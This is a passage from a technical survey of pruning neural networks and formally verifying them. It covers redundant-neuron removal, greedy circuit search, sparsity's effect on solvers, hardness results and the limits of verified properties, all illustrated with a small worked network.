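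The other kind of redundancy applies to classifiers. A neuron is result-preserving redundant if replacing it never changes the predicted class. In the paper's example, a network with one input chooses class 1 above 0.1 and class 2 below. One neuron is active only above 0.2, where it increases the lead of class 1. At an input of 0.5, classes 1 and 2 score 1.3 and 0.3 with this neuron and 1.0 and 0.6 without it, so the network still chooses class 1. The verifier proves that the prediction stays the same for all inputs by searching for an input that the two versions classify differently and finding none. Removing such a neuron can still change the scores, so limits on them may no longer hold.

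### Slicing the input region

Few neurons are redundant over the whole input region, but many more are redundant over a small part of it. If an engineer cuts the unit square into 16 equal squares, $h_2$ is always active in 13 of them and always inactive in one, so the small network is a single linear formula in each of those 14 squares.

Lahav and Katz divided the input region of an ACAS Xu network into 32,768 parts by cutting the range of each of its five inputs into eight. Each part has its own simplified network, which the system uses for inputs in that part. Mixed-integer bounds alone proved that 67.3% of the neurons were phase-redundant in an average part. On a random sample of 50 parts, the full procedure removed 82.5% of the neurons (70.2% phase-redundant and 12.3% result-preserving). The paper's introduction gives the reduction as up to 71%, and Lahav and Katz do not explain the difference.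 The procedure removed every neuron in some parts but only 58% in another.

For the result-preserving neurons, Lahav and Katz first tested each neuron alone, then used random inputs to assemble a group that seemed safe to remove, and then checked the group with the verifier. This worked in 75% of the parts they tried.

Each network is small, but if the sample is typical, the 32,768 networks together have about 5,700 times as many neurons as the original. Lahav and Katz recommend slicing where storage is plentiful and speed matters, conditions that a small drone may not meet. The number of parts also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method does not suit image classifiers.

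The paper gives no total running time, only limits of ten seconds for each mixed-integer problem and four hours for each verification query. With two bounds for each of 300 neurons, the first step alone involves almost 20 million mixed-integer problems.

### Greedy removal

Hadad and colleagues ask the verifier for approval throughout the search. They look for a circuit, a part of the network whose output stays within $\delta$ of the full network's output everywhere in an input region:

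$$|f_C(x) - f(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}$$

Here $f_C$ is the network with every component outside the circuit $C$ fixed at 0, as in node pruning. The verifier checks the condition with the two-copy encoding.

The search is greedy. It starts with the whole network and goes through the components one by one, from output to input. It removes a component if the verifier proves that the condition still holds without it, and otherwise keeps it.

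The same procedure works with any condition that a verifier can check, including a safety property. Suppose an engineer wants to remove edges from the small network while keeping $y \le 1.6$, and the candidates are the three edges of $h_2$. The search first tries removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$, but the output can then reach 2, so the edge stays. It can safely remove the edge from $x_2$ to $h_2$ but not the edge from $h_2$ to $y$, so the first pass removes one edge.

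A second pass also removes the edge from $x_1$. With the edge from $x_2$ already gone, this leaves $h_2$ constant at 0.5 and the maximum at 1.5. If the search had tried the edge from $x_2$ first, one pass would have removed both edges.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. They illustrate these with the XOR network described earlier. Its six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ means XOR. A circuit meets the condition if it outputs $x_2$ on every input, as the whole network does.

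| Kind | Requirement | Example circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is necessary | All six components |
| Locally minimal | No single component can go | $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$ |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components can go | $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit anywhere in the network is smaller | $x_2$ |

The first circuit is not locally minimal because the component that computes 0 can be removed. (The other five components form a locally minimal circuit, since removing any one of them changes the output, although Hadad and colleagues give them as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.) The second circuit is not subset-minimal because both copies of $x_1$ can be removed together. The third has no removable part, but the fourth is smaller.

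Stronger kinds of minimality take more queries. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log_2 n$ queries. A single greedy pass takes $n$ queries. Repeating the pass until nothing changes takes up to about $n^2/2$ queries and gives a locally minimal circuit.

Repetition does not guarantee a subset-minimal circuit. Consider a network that computes

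$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1, with the three terms as components, and require the circuit to match it exactly. Removing any one term changes the output, so the greedy search stops immediately. But the two ReLU terms cancel, and removing both leaves $y = x$.

The greedy search cannot get stuck in this way if the condition is monotonic, meaning that putting components back never breaks it. Suppose the search ends with a circuit $C$, and a smaller circuit $C'$ inside $C$ also meets the condition. Take a component that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the search tested that component, the rest of the current circuit still contained all of $C'$, so by monotonicity the rest met the condition and the search would have removed the component. But the component is in $C$, so no such $C'$ exists. The same argument shows that a single pass is enough.

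When removed components are fixed at 0, closeness to the original network and safety are not monotonic in general, because removing another component can restore a property that an earlier removal broke. A greedy search for prunable edges can therefore prove that its result is safe without proving that no more edges can be removed.

### What the proofs add over sampling

Hadad and colleagues compared the proof-based search with a version that tests each removal only on sample inputs. Each run used three images of the same class and required the score for that class to stay within a tolerance. Afterwards, the verifier α,β-CROWN checked whether each circuit met the tolerance for all small changes to the images. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolution filters for CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and images of an aircraft's runway position (TaxiNet).

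| Dataset | Robust, sampled | Robust, proved | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The 100% follows from the method, since the search makes only removals that the verifier accepts. The differences in circuit size and search time are more informative. On MNIST, the proved circuits kept about three more neurons on average and took around 2,000 times as long to find. The MNIST network was tiny, with layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons after the input, and the CIFAR-10 network had only 72 filters.

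The sampling method was also a weak baseline. It tested removals only on the three original images, while the verifier later checked the results over a region that included altered ones. Including some altered images in the tests would probably have raised the method's score, though without a guarantee.

The results depend heavily on the size of the region. When the amount each MNIST pixel could change rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the share of sampled circuits that were robust fell from 46% to zero, and the average size of the proved circuits rose from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, most of the network.

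The tolerance for MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 2.0 and applied only to the score of the correct class, so a circuit could meet it and still predict a different class. In a separate MNIST test, Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Under this condition 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, but they had only 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the proved circuits.

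*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that the circuit search would find the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset. This does not establish that the circuit agrees with the full network on other inputs.

### Constraints on sample inputs only

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, a paper first posted in 2023, prune a network so that a verifier can prove more about it afterwards. Their method takes one layer at a time and uses a linear program to choose new weights and biases with the smallest total absolute value, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. For every image in a validation set, the program requires that

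- each neuron in the layer keeps its phase,
- its output changes by no more than a chosen tolerance, and
- the network still predicts the same class, with an extra margin if the engineer wants one.

The program is linear because each image is a constant and only the layer's weights and biases are unknown, whereas a verification formula fixes the weights and biases and leaves the input unknown. Fixing the phase of each ReLU removes the need to split on ReLU cases.

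The constraints apply only to the validation images and not to the regions around them, despite the "hard robustness guarantees" in the paper's title. Suppose that, for the small network, the validation set consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the tolerance is zero, and the program adjusts only $h_2$. The sum in $h_2$ is 0.5 at both points. The smallest weights that reproduce it are zeros with a bias of 0.5, so the program cuts both incoming edges. The output is unchanged at both validation points but rises from −0.5 to 0.5 at (1, 0). The engineer therefore has to verify the new network from scratch.

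That verification is much more likely to succeed. On an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, the verifier ERAN proved robustness for 13.5% of the test images before the change and 74.5% after it, when each pixel could vary by 0.02. The paper's largest relative improvement was on the same network with a variation of 0.03, where ERAN proved robustness for one of 200 images before the change and 76 after it. Producing the new networks took between 40 seconds and about ten minutes.

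One likely reason is that the program removes weights that make no difference on the validation images. If a pixel is black in all of these images, its weights affect none of the constraints, so the program sets them to zero. A robustness query lets that pixel vary, which widens the bounds of every neuron it reaches in the original network but has no effect in the new one.

Magnitude pruning doesn't target these weights. Baninajjar and colleagues proved robustness for up to 46 times as many MNIST images with their networks as with magnitude-pruned networks of similar accuracy. The factor was up to 19 for networks that detect epileptic seizures and up to 27 for ones that detect irregular heartbeats. On the seizure data, their method lowered average accuracy from 85.7% to 82.5%, while magnitude pruning to a similar sparsity lowered it to 68.4%.

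ERAN is incomplete, so these gains might only mean that its approximations fit the new networks better. To check this, Baninajjar and colleagues also ran Marabou, which is complete, on their smallest MNIST classifier. They ran 1,800 queries, nine for each of 200 images (one per wrong class), with a limit of ten minutes per image.

| Marabou's answer | Original network | New network |
|---|---|---|
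| Robust | 41 | 1,237 |
| Not robust | 805 | 275 |
| Timeout | 954 | 288 |

In 269 cases the original network had a counterexample and the new one was provably robust, so the new network is more robust as well as easier to verify. The new network was also robust in all 41 cases where the original had been proved robust, although the linear program did not guarantee this.

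## How sparsity changes the cost and outcome of verification

Baninajjar and colleagues' pruned networks were both easier to verify and more robust, but pruning does not always have both effects. It can help a solver answer faster, help a verifier prove more of the properties that are true, and make more properties true. Only the last effect makes a network safer. The number of proved properties rises with either of the last two effects, so an increase does not show which one occurred.

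The table shows the small network as pruning removes the three edges of $h_2$ one after another. The range of $y$ comes from interval arithmetic.

| Edges removed | Range of $y$ | Width | Undecided phases | Largest $y$ | $y \le 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 to 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Holds |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | −0.5 to 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ as well | −0.5 to 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | Holds |
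| $h_2$ to $y$ as well | 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Fails |

The width never grows, and after two removals the solver has no phase left to branch on. The property holds for the first and third networks and fails for the second and fourth. The third network has the same maximum output as the original, so it is no safer with respect to this property. But interval arithmetic alone proves the property for the third network and not for the original, so a benchmark that counted such proofs would record an improvement.

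### Does pruning always tighten the intervals?

Multiplying a range from $l$ to $u$ by a weight $w$ gives a range of width $|w|(u-l)$. The widths of a neuron's incoming terms add up and the bias cancels, so its sum has a range of width

$$U - L = \sum_i |w_i|\,(u_i - l_i)$$

Setting a weight to zero removes one term from the sum that gives the width of a neuron's pre-activation range. No term in that sum is negative, so the range cannot widen. A ReLU cannot widen a range either, because $\max(0,U) - \max(0,L) \le U - L$. Lastruccio and colleagues use these two facts to argue, layer by layer, that zeroing weights never widens any range in the network.

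The proof has a gap because its step from one layer to the next assumes that the pruned range lies inside the original one, which is not always true, as the earlier example with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 showed. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the width of its output range depends on where its input range lies as well as on how wide that range is.

The small network gives a counterexample when $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.25 and $x_2$ between 0.75 and 1. For these inputs, $z_2$ lies between −0.5 and 0, so $h_2$ is always 0 and the range of $y$ has width 0.5. Cutting the edge from $x_2$ to $h_2$ halves the width of the range of $z_2$ but shifts that range up, to between 0.5 and 0.75. As a result, $h_2$ varies and the width of the range of $y$ rises to 0.75.

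The claim is true if every input or neuron that loses an outgoing edge has 0 in its original range. The range of each deleted term then includes 0, so the new range of the sum lies inside the old one. ReLUs and later layers preserve this containment, because input ranges that lie inside the old ones produce output ranges that do too. By induction, every range in the pruned network lies inside its old range, and every neuron that the old bounds showed to be stable remains stable. On the full unit square, the original ranges of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $h_2$ all include 0, so none of the widths in the table can exceed 3.5. For an image classifier, the condition can fail at a bright pixel, because its range of allowed values excludes 0.

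Even the corrected guarantee is no longer assured after fine-tuning, because the remaining weights can grow. Cutting the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ reduces the width of $z_1$ from 2 to 1. The least-squares adjustment described earlier raised the surviving weight to 1.75, which increases the width to 1.75. A weight above 2 would have made the range wider than before pruning. Lastruccio and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can undo the tightening, but in their experiments the average width fell as sparsity rose, even though they fine-tuned every pruned network.

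### Why tighter bounds speed up the solver

Mixed-integer solvers usually encode a ReLU with a variable $\delta$ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le z - L(1-\delta), \quad h \le U\delta$$

This is the big-M formulation, named after the large constants that $L$ and $U$ often become. While $\delta$ is undecided, the solver lets it take any value between 0 and 1, and the constraints describe the triangle relaxation. The triangle has area $-LU/2$. For $h_2$ on the unit square, pruning the edge from $x_1$ reduces this area from 0.375 to 0.125. A smaller triangle allows fewer false solutions, so the solver can close more branches without splitting them further.

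Lastruccio and colleagues give two other reasons for the speedup. A smaller or sparser set of constraints makes each linear program faster to solve, and fewer 0/1 variables leave the solver fewer phases to branch on. The second matters more, as the earlier comparison of full-width and reduced encodings suggested.

To measure the combined effect, they trained 1,040 networks, some of them pruned, with between about 10,000 and 200,000 parameters. Three quarters of the networks approximate a test function of two variables with several peaks and valleys, and the task was to find the lowest output. The rest model a chemical plant, and the task was to maximize the hydrogen in its product. Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS each ran for up to two hours per network.

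Pruning made the search between ten and ten thousand times as fast, and the gains were larger on larger networks. The search timed out on many large unpruned networks, so their true speedup is unknown. Gurobi could solve the largest networks trained to imitate the test function after magnitude pruning removed 80% of the neurons or 99% of the weights. Removing 60% of the neurons was enough when training included structured perspective regularization, a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's incoming weights towards zero together.

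Some of the largest gains came in deep networks, because interval arithmetic compounds its overestimates from layer to layer. In unpruned networks with 20 layers of 102 neurons, the average interval width reached about $10^{10}$, and pruning with the special penalty reduced it by up to ten orders of magnitude. Deep, narrow networks also lost the most accuracy. In the smallest of them, removing 99% of the weights raised the average percentage error by up to 70 points.

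The benchmark measures optimization, which is related to verification but different from it. Knowing the exact minimum of an output is enough to check $y \ge c$ for any $c$, whereas a verifier given a single $c$ can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample or its bounds prove the property. The networks also have only two inputs, far fewer than an image classifier. Each pruned network has its own minimum, so a faster search doesn't show whether the pruned network still satisfies a limit that the original satisfied.

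### Neurons, weights and the type of solver

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment comparing the two kinds of pruning on robustness questions. The networks had 112 or 224 hidden neurons and were trained to classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images. Three verifiers had ten minutes per question: Marabou, an SMT-based solver; MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming; and ERAN, which combines fast bounds with mixed-integer programming. The table totals the questions solved on the four networks at the strongest pruning level.

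| Network | Marabou (of 76) | MIPVerify (of 80) | ERAN (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 90% of weights removed | 19 | 10 | 33 |
| 75–80% of neurons removed | 55 | 67 | 79 |
| Sparse training, nothing removed | 0 | 71 | 80 |

The number of ReLUs affected verification more than the number of weights did. In the smaller network, neuron pruning left 27 hidden neurons and 9,624 weights, while weight pruning left all 112 neurons but only 5,290 weights. The verifiers still did much better on the neuron-pruned version. Sparse training, the first stage of the neuron pruning method, adds a penalty that drives the scale of many neurons to zero. MIPVerify and ERAN could apparently drop those neurons by themselves. In the cases that Guidotti and colleagues inspected, the solver's problem had less than a quarter as many integer variables as for the weight-pruned network.

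The gains needed heavy pruning. With half the neurons or 70% of the weights removed, the three tools together solved only one question on the larger networks.

Marabou's zeros in the last row should be read with caution because Guidotti and colleagues counted some of its answers as timeouts. On some sparse networks, Marabou returned UNSAT immediately, which they suspected was due to numerical errors. MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number", and its developers confirmed that the sparse matrices had caused numerical problems in the underlying solver. An engineer who suddenly gets many instant proofs after pruning should therefore check them with another tool.

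When Guidotti and colleagues ran ERAN without its mixed-integer solver, neuron pruning lost most of its advantage over weight pruning. The remaining method only propagates bounds, so its running time depends on the amount of arithmetic. On the smaller MNIST network, it took 2.12 seconds per image before pruning, 0.40 after neuron pruning and 0.23 after weight pruning. Weight-pruned networks were faster in eight of the twelve comparisons.

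The networks that were easiest to verify were not the most robust. Under a simple gradient-based attack, the smaller MNIST network had a robustness score of 0.322 before pruning. Strong weight pruning raised it slightly, to 0.346, while strong neuron pruning lowered it to 0.170.

Removing individual weights helps a great deal when verifying binarized networks with SAT solvers. Each neuron outputs one of two values, depending on whether enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights, and the SAT formula has to count the matches. Setting a weight to zero removes its input from the count. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron's weights change from 1, −1 and 1 to 1, 0 and 0. The neuron then copies its first input, so the formula needs no counter for it.

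The networks had 623,000 weights, and sparse training left between 32,000 and 41,000 of them nonzero. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and rose on the other two datasets. The solver failed on every question about the dense networks, usually because it ran out of memory. For the sparse networks, it answered at least 95% of the questions within 100 seconds in all settings but one.

Narodytska and colleagues then added a training penalty that makes more neurons stable, which made the solver another three to six times faster. But in one comparison on MNIST, the number of images with a successful attack rose from 13 to 43 out of 100. These were real counterexamples, so the penalty had made the network less robust as well as easier to analyse.

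Another advantage of SAT solvers is that many can output a proof for a separate program to check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) extends both the solver and the proof checker to handle the constraints of binarized neurons directly. Checking such a proof would expose an incorrect UNSAT answer of the kind that Guidotti and colleagues suspected.

### More proofs without more robustness

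In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish a network's true robustness from the tightness of the verifier's bounds. They pruned a seven-layer image classifier in up to 16 rounds, retraining after each, and ran the verifier β-CROWN on 200 images for at most five minutes each. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two kinds of training. Adversarial training uses images altered to make the network misclassify them. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each image and penalizes the network when those bounds permit a wrong answer.

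| Training | Removed | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Nothing | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 278.9 |
| Adversarial | 65% of channels | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 72.9 |
| Certified | Nothing | 54.1% | Not reported | 43.0% | 6.7 |
| Certified | 79% of weights | 62.2% | Not reported | 51.2% | 6.1 |

With adversarial training, pruning raised the share of images proved robust from 1.5% to 26.0%, but that does not establish that it made the network more robust. The true share of robust images is at least the proved share and, if the test images are comparable, at most the accuracy under attack. It therefore lies between 1.5% and 68.6% for the unpruned network and between 26.0% and 49.6% for the pruned one. Because these ranges overlap, pruning may have made the network less robust, although it clearly made it easier to verify.

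With certified training, accuracy rose by 8.1 points and the proved share by 8.2 points. (The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the 8.2-point gain to "standard training".) Only a correctly classified image can count as proved robust, so most of the gain in the proved share reflects better classification. Among correctly classified images, the proved share rose only from 79% to 82%.

The comparison also favours pruning somewhat, because Li and colleagues verified the network from every pruning round and reported the best, but had only one version of the unpruned network.

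They attribute the easier proofs partly to stability, since the share of unstable neurons generally fell as sparsity increased. To encourage stability, they added a training penalty based on $-LU$, which is twice the area of a neuron's relaxation triangle. But if every neuron became stable, the network would compute a single linear function over the region, and they think this is why accuracy fell under adversarial training.

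A verifier can also save time by giving up some proofs. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer et al. (2026) drop stable active neurons from the verifier's semidefinite programming relaxation without changing the network. Semidefinite programming takes more computation than linear programming. In one of their formulations, dropping these neurons cut computing time by more than half, whatever the ratio of stable to unstable neurons. It also loosened the bound, but less so when there were more stable neurons.

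Some claims about pruning and robustness concern a bound rather than the network's behaviour. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, study networks that control simulated robots while an attacker distorts their sensor readings. They bound the loss in performance by a quantity proportional to

$$\tilde{L} = \prod_k \min\left\{ \lVert W_k \rVert_F,\; \sqrt{\lVert W_k \rVert_1 \lVert W_k \rVert_\infty} \right\}$$

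where $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer $k$. The three norms measure its size by the root of the sum of squared weights, the largest column total and the largest row total of absolute weights. Setting an entry to zero cannot increase any of them, so pruning cannot raise the bound. Pedley and colleagues note that later training can.

Pruning can make the network more sensitive even when it improves the guarantee by lowering $\tilde{L}$. For the small network, $\tilde{L}$ is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. Where both hidden neurons are active, $y = 2x_2 - 0.5$, so the output's steepest rate of change is 2. Removing the edge from $x_1$ to $h_2$ lowers $\tilde{L}$ to about 2.45. But where both neurons are active, the output is now $x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5$, and its steepest rate of change rises to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24.

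Moderate pruning often seems to improve robustness in practice. Pedley and colleagues report up to 25% higher certified robustness on three simulated robots, with at least 95% of the original performance. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, found that removing filters or layers made image classifiers more resistant to several attacks without any training on attacked images. Their evidence is empirical, so a network that resists the attacks they tried may still fail under a stronger one.

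### Is there a best pruning ratio?

Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, varied the pruning ratio while holding accuracy nearly constant. They trained ten small residual networks (ResNet4) on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. They removed between 10% and 80% of each network's convolutional weights by magnitude, then retrained the network until it reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. Matching accuracy avoids the main difficulty in interpreting Li and colleagues' results.

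The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked 100 images per network, with a time limit of five minutes per image. The table shows how many of the 100 MNIST images it proved robust, as a mean and standard deviation over ten networks.

| Weights removed | $\varepsilon = 0.006$ | $\varepsilon = 0.007$ | $\varepsilon = 0.008$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 22.3 ± 20.5 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 11.8 ± 13.1 |
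| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 25.1 ± 24.8 |
| 50% | 84.5 ± 13.2 | 54.7 ± 22.8 | 19.7 ± 21.2 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 2.1 ± 4.3 |

Le and Cao have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the best pruning ratio for MNIST is 40–50%. At $\varepsilon = 0.007$, removing 40% of the weights raised the average by 5.4 images, while networks with the same pruning ratio differed from one another by a standard deviation of about 28. If the two groups of ten networks are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 12.5 images. Removing 20% of the weights lowered the average by 12.7 images, more than twice the gain at 40%, and there is no obvious mechanism by which light pruning would hurt and moderate pruning would help. The drop at 80% is much clearer, at more than three standard errors for each $\varepsilon$.

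On the Mars images, heavier pruning gave better results for small $\varepsilon$. The next table compares the unpruned networks with the best of the eight pruning ratios.

| $\varepsilon$ | Unpruned | Best pruned | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 70% |
| 0.0005 | 67.5 ± 4.9 | 71.1 ± 5.4 | 80% |
| 0.0006 | 62.1 ± 5.9 | 65.3 ± 2.8 | 70% |
| 0.0007 | 55.8 ± 6.3 | 57.3 ± 6.8 | 60% |
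| 0.0008 | 48.4 ± 6.0 | 48.3 ± 6.6 | 80% |
| 0.0009 | 39.1 ± 11.8 | 39.1 ± 8.5 | 70% |

The largest gain, 4.8 images at $\varepsilon = 0.0003$, is about 2.4 standard errors. It is the best of eight pruning ratios at one of six values of $\varepsilon$, so it is weaker evidence than the same gain in a single planned comparison, which would be fairly persuasive. At the two largest values of $\varepsilon$, pruning brought no gain. The abstract recommends pruning 70–90% for this dataset, although the highest ratio tested was 80%. Each pruned network was made from one of the unpruned ones, so comparing them pair by pair might reveal a more consistent effect, but Le and Cao report only group averages.

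The results indicate that an engineer can remove most of the convolutional weights from these Mars classifiers without a noticeable loss of provable robustness, but not on MNIST. Le and Cao leave the reason for the difference to future work.

The counts also don't show why the other images were not proved robust. An image may have a counterexample, or α,β-CROWN may have run out of time. On MNIST with 80% of the weights removed and $\varepsilon = 0.008$, about 98 of 100 images were not proved robust. Heavy pruning may have made the networks less robust or made true properties harder to prove, and separate counts of SAT and unknown answers would have helped to tell which.

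### Very sparse networks can still be hard

The speedups in these experiments are typical of trained networks, but sparsity itself does not guarantee them. Verification remains NP-hard even for severely restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer, and also showed that it holds when the weights and biases take only three values (a negative number, zero and a positive number). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks with four neurons per layer, in which no neuron can have more than four incoming edges, provided that the number of layers may grow.

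Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that even a network with a single input can be hard to verify if it is deep enough. Limiting both the number of inputs and the depth helps. With $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and $n$ hidden neurons, a program can enumerate all the linear pieces of the network's function in a number of steps growing roughly as $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, which is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ and $\ell$ are fixed. Froese and colleagues also show that no essentially faster algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, but the 3-SAT algorithms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October 2026 refuted that hypothesis. The NP-hardness results do not depend on it.

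*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) left open whether one hidden layer is still hard if each ReLU has at most two incoming edges. It is, as a short reduction shows. The independent set problem asks whether a graph of $n$ points contains $k$ points with no link between any two of them, and it is NP-hard even if no point has more than three links. Give each point an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

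$$y = 4\sum_i \left[\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac14 - x_i\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x_i - \tfrac34\right)\right] + \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \sum_{i,j\ \text{linked}} \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$$

The first sum is largest when every input is 0 or 1, the second counts the chosen points, and the third subtracts 1 for each link between two chosen points. Rounding an input down to 0 if it is at most ¾, and up to 1 otherwise, never lowers $y$. So $y$ reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 0 or 1, and its value there is $n$ plus the number of chosen points minus the number of links between them. If this value is at least $n + k$, dropping one point from each of those links leaves at least $k$ points with no links between them. So $y$ can reach $n + k$ exactly when the graph has $k$ points with no links between them, and a verifier that could always decide the property $y < n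 + k$ would solve the independent set problem.

With 1,000 points, at least 99.8% of the possible weights in the first layer are zero. But every hidden neuron except those that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ is unstable, so the solver may still have to decide thousands of phases.

Verification becomes easy if each hidden neuron has only one incoming edge. Each hidden neuron then depends on a single input, so the output is a sum of separate functions of $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on. If the inputs have independent bounds and the property limits one output, a program can maximize each function separately and add the results. Verification is also easy if pruning leaves every ReLU stable, however many edges remain. Each neuron then computes a linear function over the region, so a linear program can decide whether the property holds, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes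 for networks without nonlinear activations.

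## What a verified property leaves unproved

Suppose an engineer removes the edge from $x_2$ to $h_2$ in the small network and leaves the other weights alone. The sum in $h_2$ becomes $x_1 + 0.5$. Both hidden neurons are now active on the whole unit square, so

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 + 0.5) = x_2 - 0.5$$

The output never exceeds 0.5, and a solver that searches for an input with $y > 1.6$ returns UNSAT. This result proves that $y \le 1.6$ for all real numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, for a network with exactly these weights, biases and missing connections, computed in exact arithmetic. It doesn't prove other properties, such as $y \ge 0$, which fails at (0, 0).

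The table shows what happens to the property when one of the other conditions changes.

| Change | Largest $y$ | $y \le 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Proved |
| $x_2$ can reach 2.5 | 2 | False |
| Edge from $h_2$ to $y$ also removed | 2 | False |
| Weight from $x_2$ to $h_1$ raised to 2 | 1.5 | True, but not proved by this answer |

In the last row, the property still holds after the change, but the engineer knows this only from a new calculation, because the original UNSAT answer is not evidence for or against this.

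### Hazards missing from the specification

A verifier checks only the properties that someone has written down, and cannot detect a missing one. The standard ACAS Xu benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has 186 questions, of which the best tools proved 139 and refuted 47. The competition also had a new benchmark of 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input grows. Ladner and colleagues report that five tools entered this benchmark and four found a counterexample for every question. The proofs of the older properties did not reveal these violations, though Ladner and colleagues do not explain whether any of them would matter in flight.

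Someone also has to decide how bad each violation is. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a robot that reads road signs. For a partly altered image, the verifier puts the score for "stop" between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot prove which sign the network will choose. It can still prove that the network will choose one of these two rather than a speed limit sign, for example. That may be enough if the robot slows down for both. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that how the outputs are grouped depends on the analyst's judgement.

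A proof of local robustness covers only one image and others very close to it. Le and Cao checked the first 100 inputs of each dataset. If an engineer instead drew 100 images at random and proved all of them robust, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 97% of images from the same source are robust, but they could conclude nothing about images from a different camera.

A proof of robustness does not show that a network is accurate. A digit classifier pruned so heavily that it labels every image "3" is perfectly robust but wrong about 90% of the time. Engineers should therefore report accuracy alongside the number of proofs, as Le and Cao do.

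A proof about a single output also does not establish that a sequence of outputs keeps a drone safe. Some benchmarks address this by combining the controller with a model of the vehicle so that they can be verified together. One of them concerns the stability of a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and two tools answered all 80 of its questions. However, the combined network has only 275 parameters, and the part that represents the quadrotor is a small network trained to approximate the real motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

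### The network that actually runs

Each step between the training program and the device can change the network. The export program may discard constant neurons, a mask may use the opposite convention from the indicators, or an engineer may fine-tune the weights after verification. In each case, the solver's answer is correct for the encoded network, which differs from the one on the device.

The simplest precaution is to build the formula from the exact file that goes onto the device and to store a cryptographic hash of the file with the result. The engineer should also run the device and the formula on a few of the same inputs. In the small example, a formula with an inverted mask would give 0 everywhere, while the real pruned network gives −0.5 at (0, 0), so testing that input would reveal the mistake. These tests don't prove that the formula is right, but they catch large errors with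 very little effort.

Some systems prune while they run, skipping different neurons on different inputs to save time or power, so they have no single pruning pattern. If the drone skipped $h_2$ whenever its battery was low, the output could then reach 2, regardless of what the solver had proved about the network with $h_2$ in place. For such a system, the engineer needs the query over all permitted patterns, with a condition $C(r)$ that admits every pattern the system can use.

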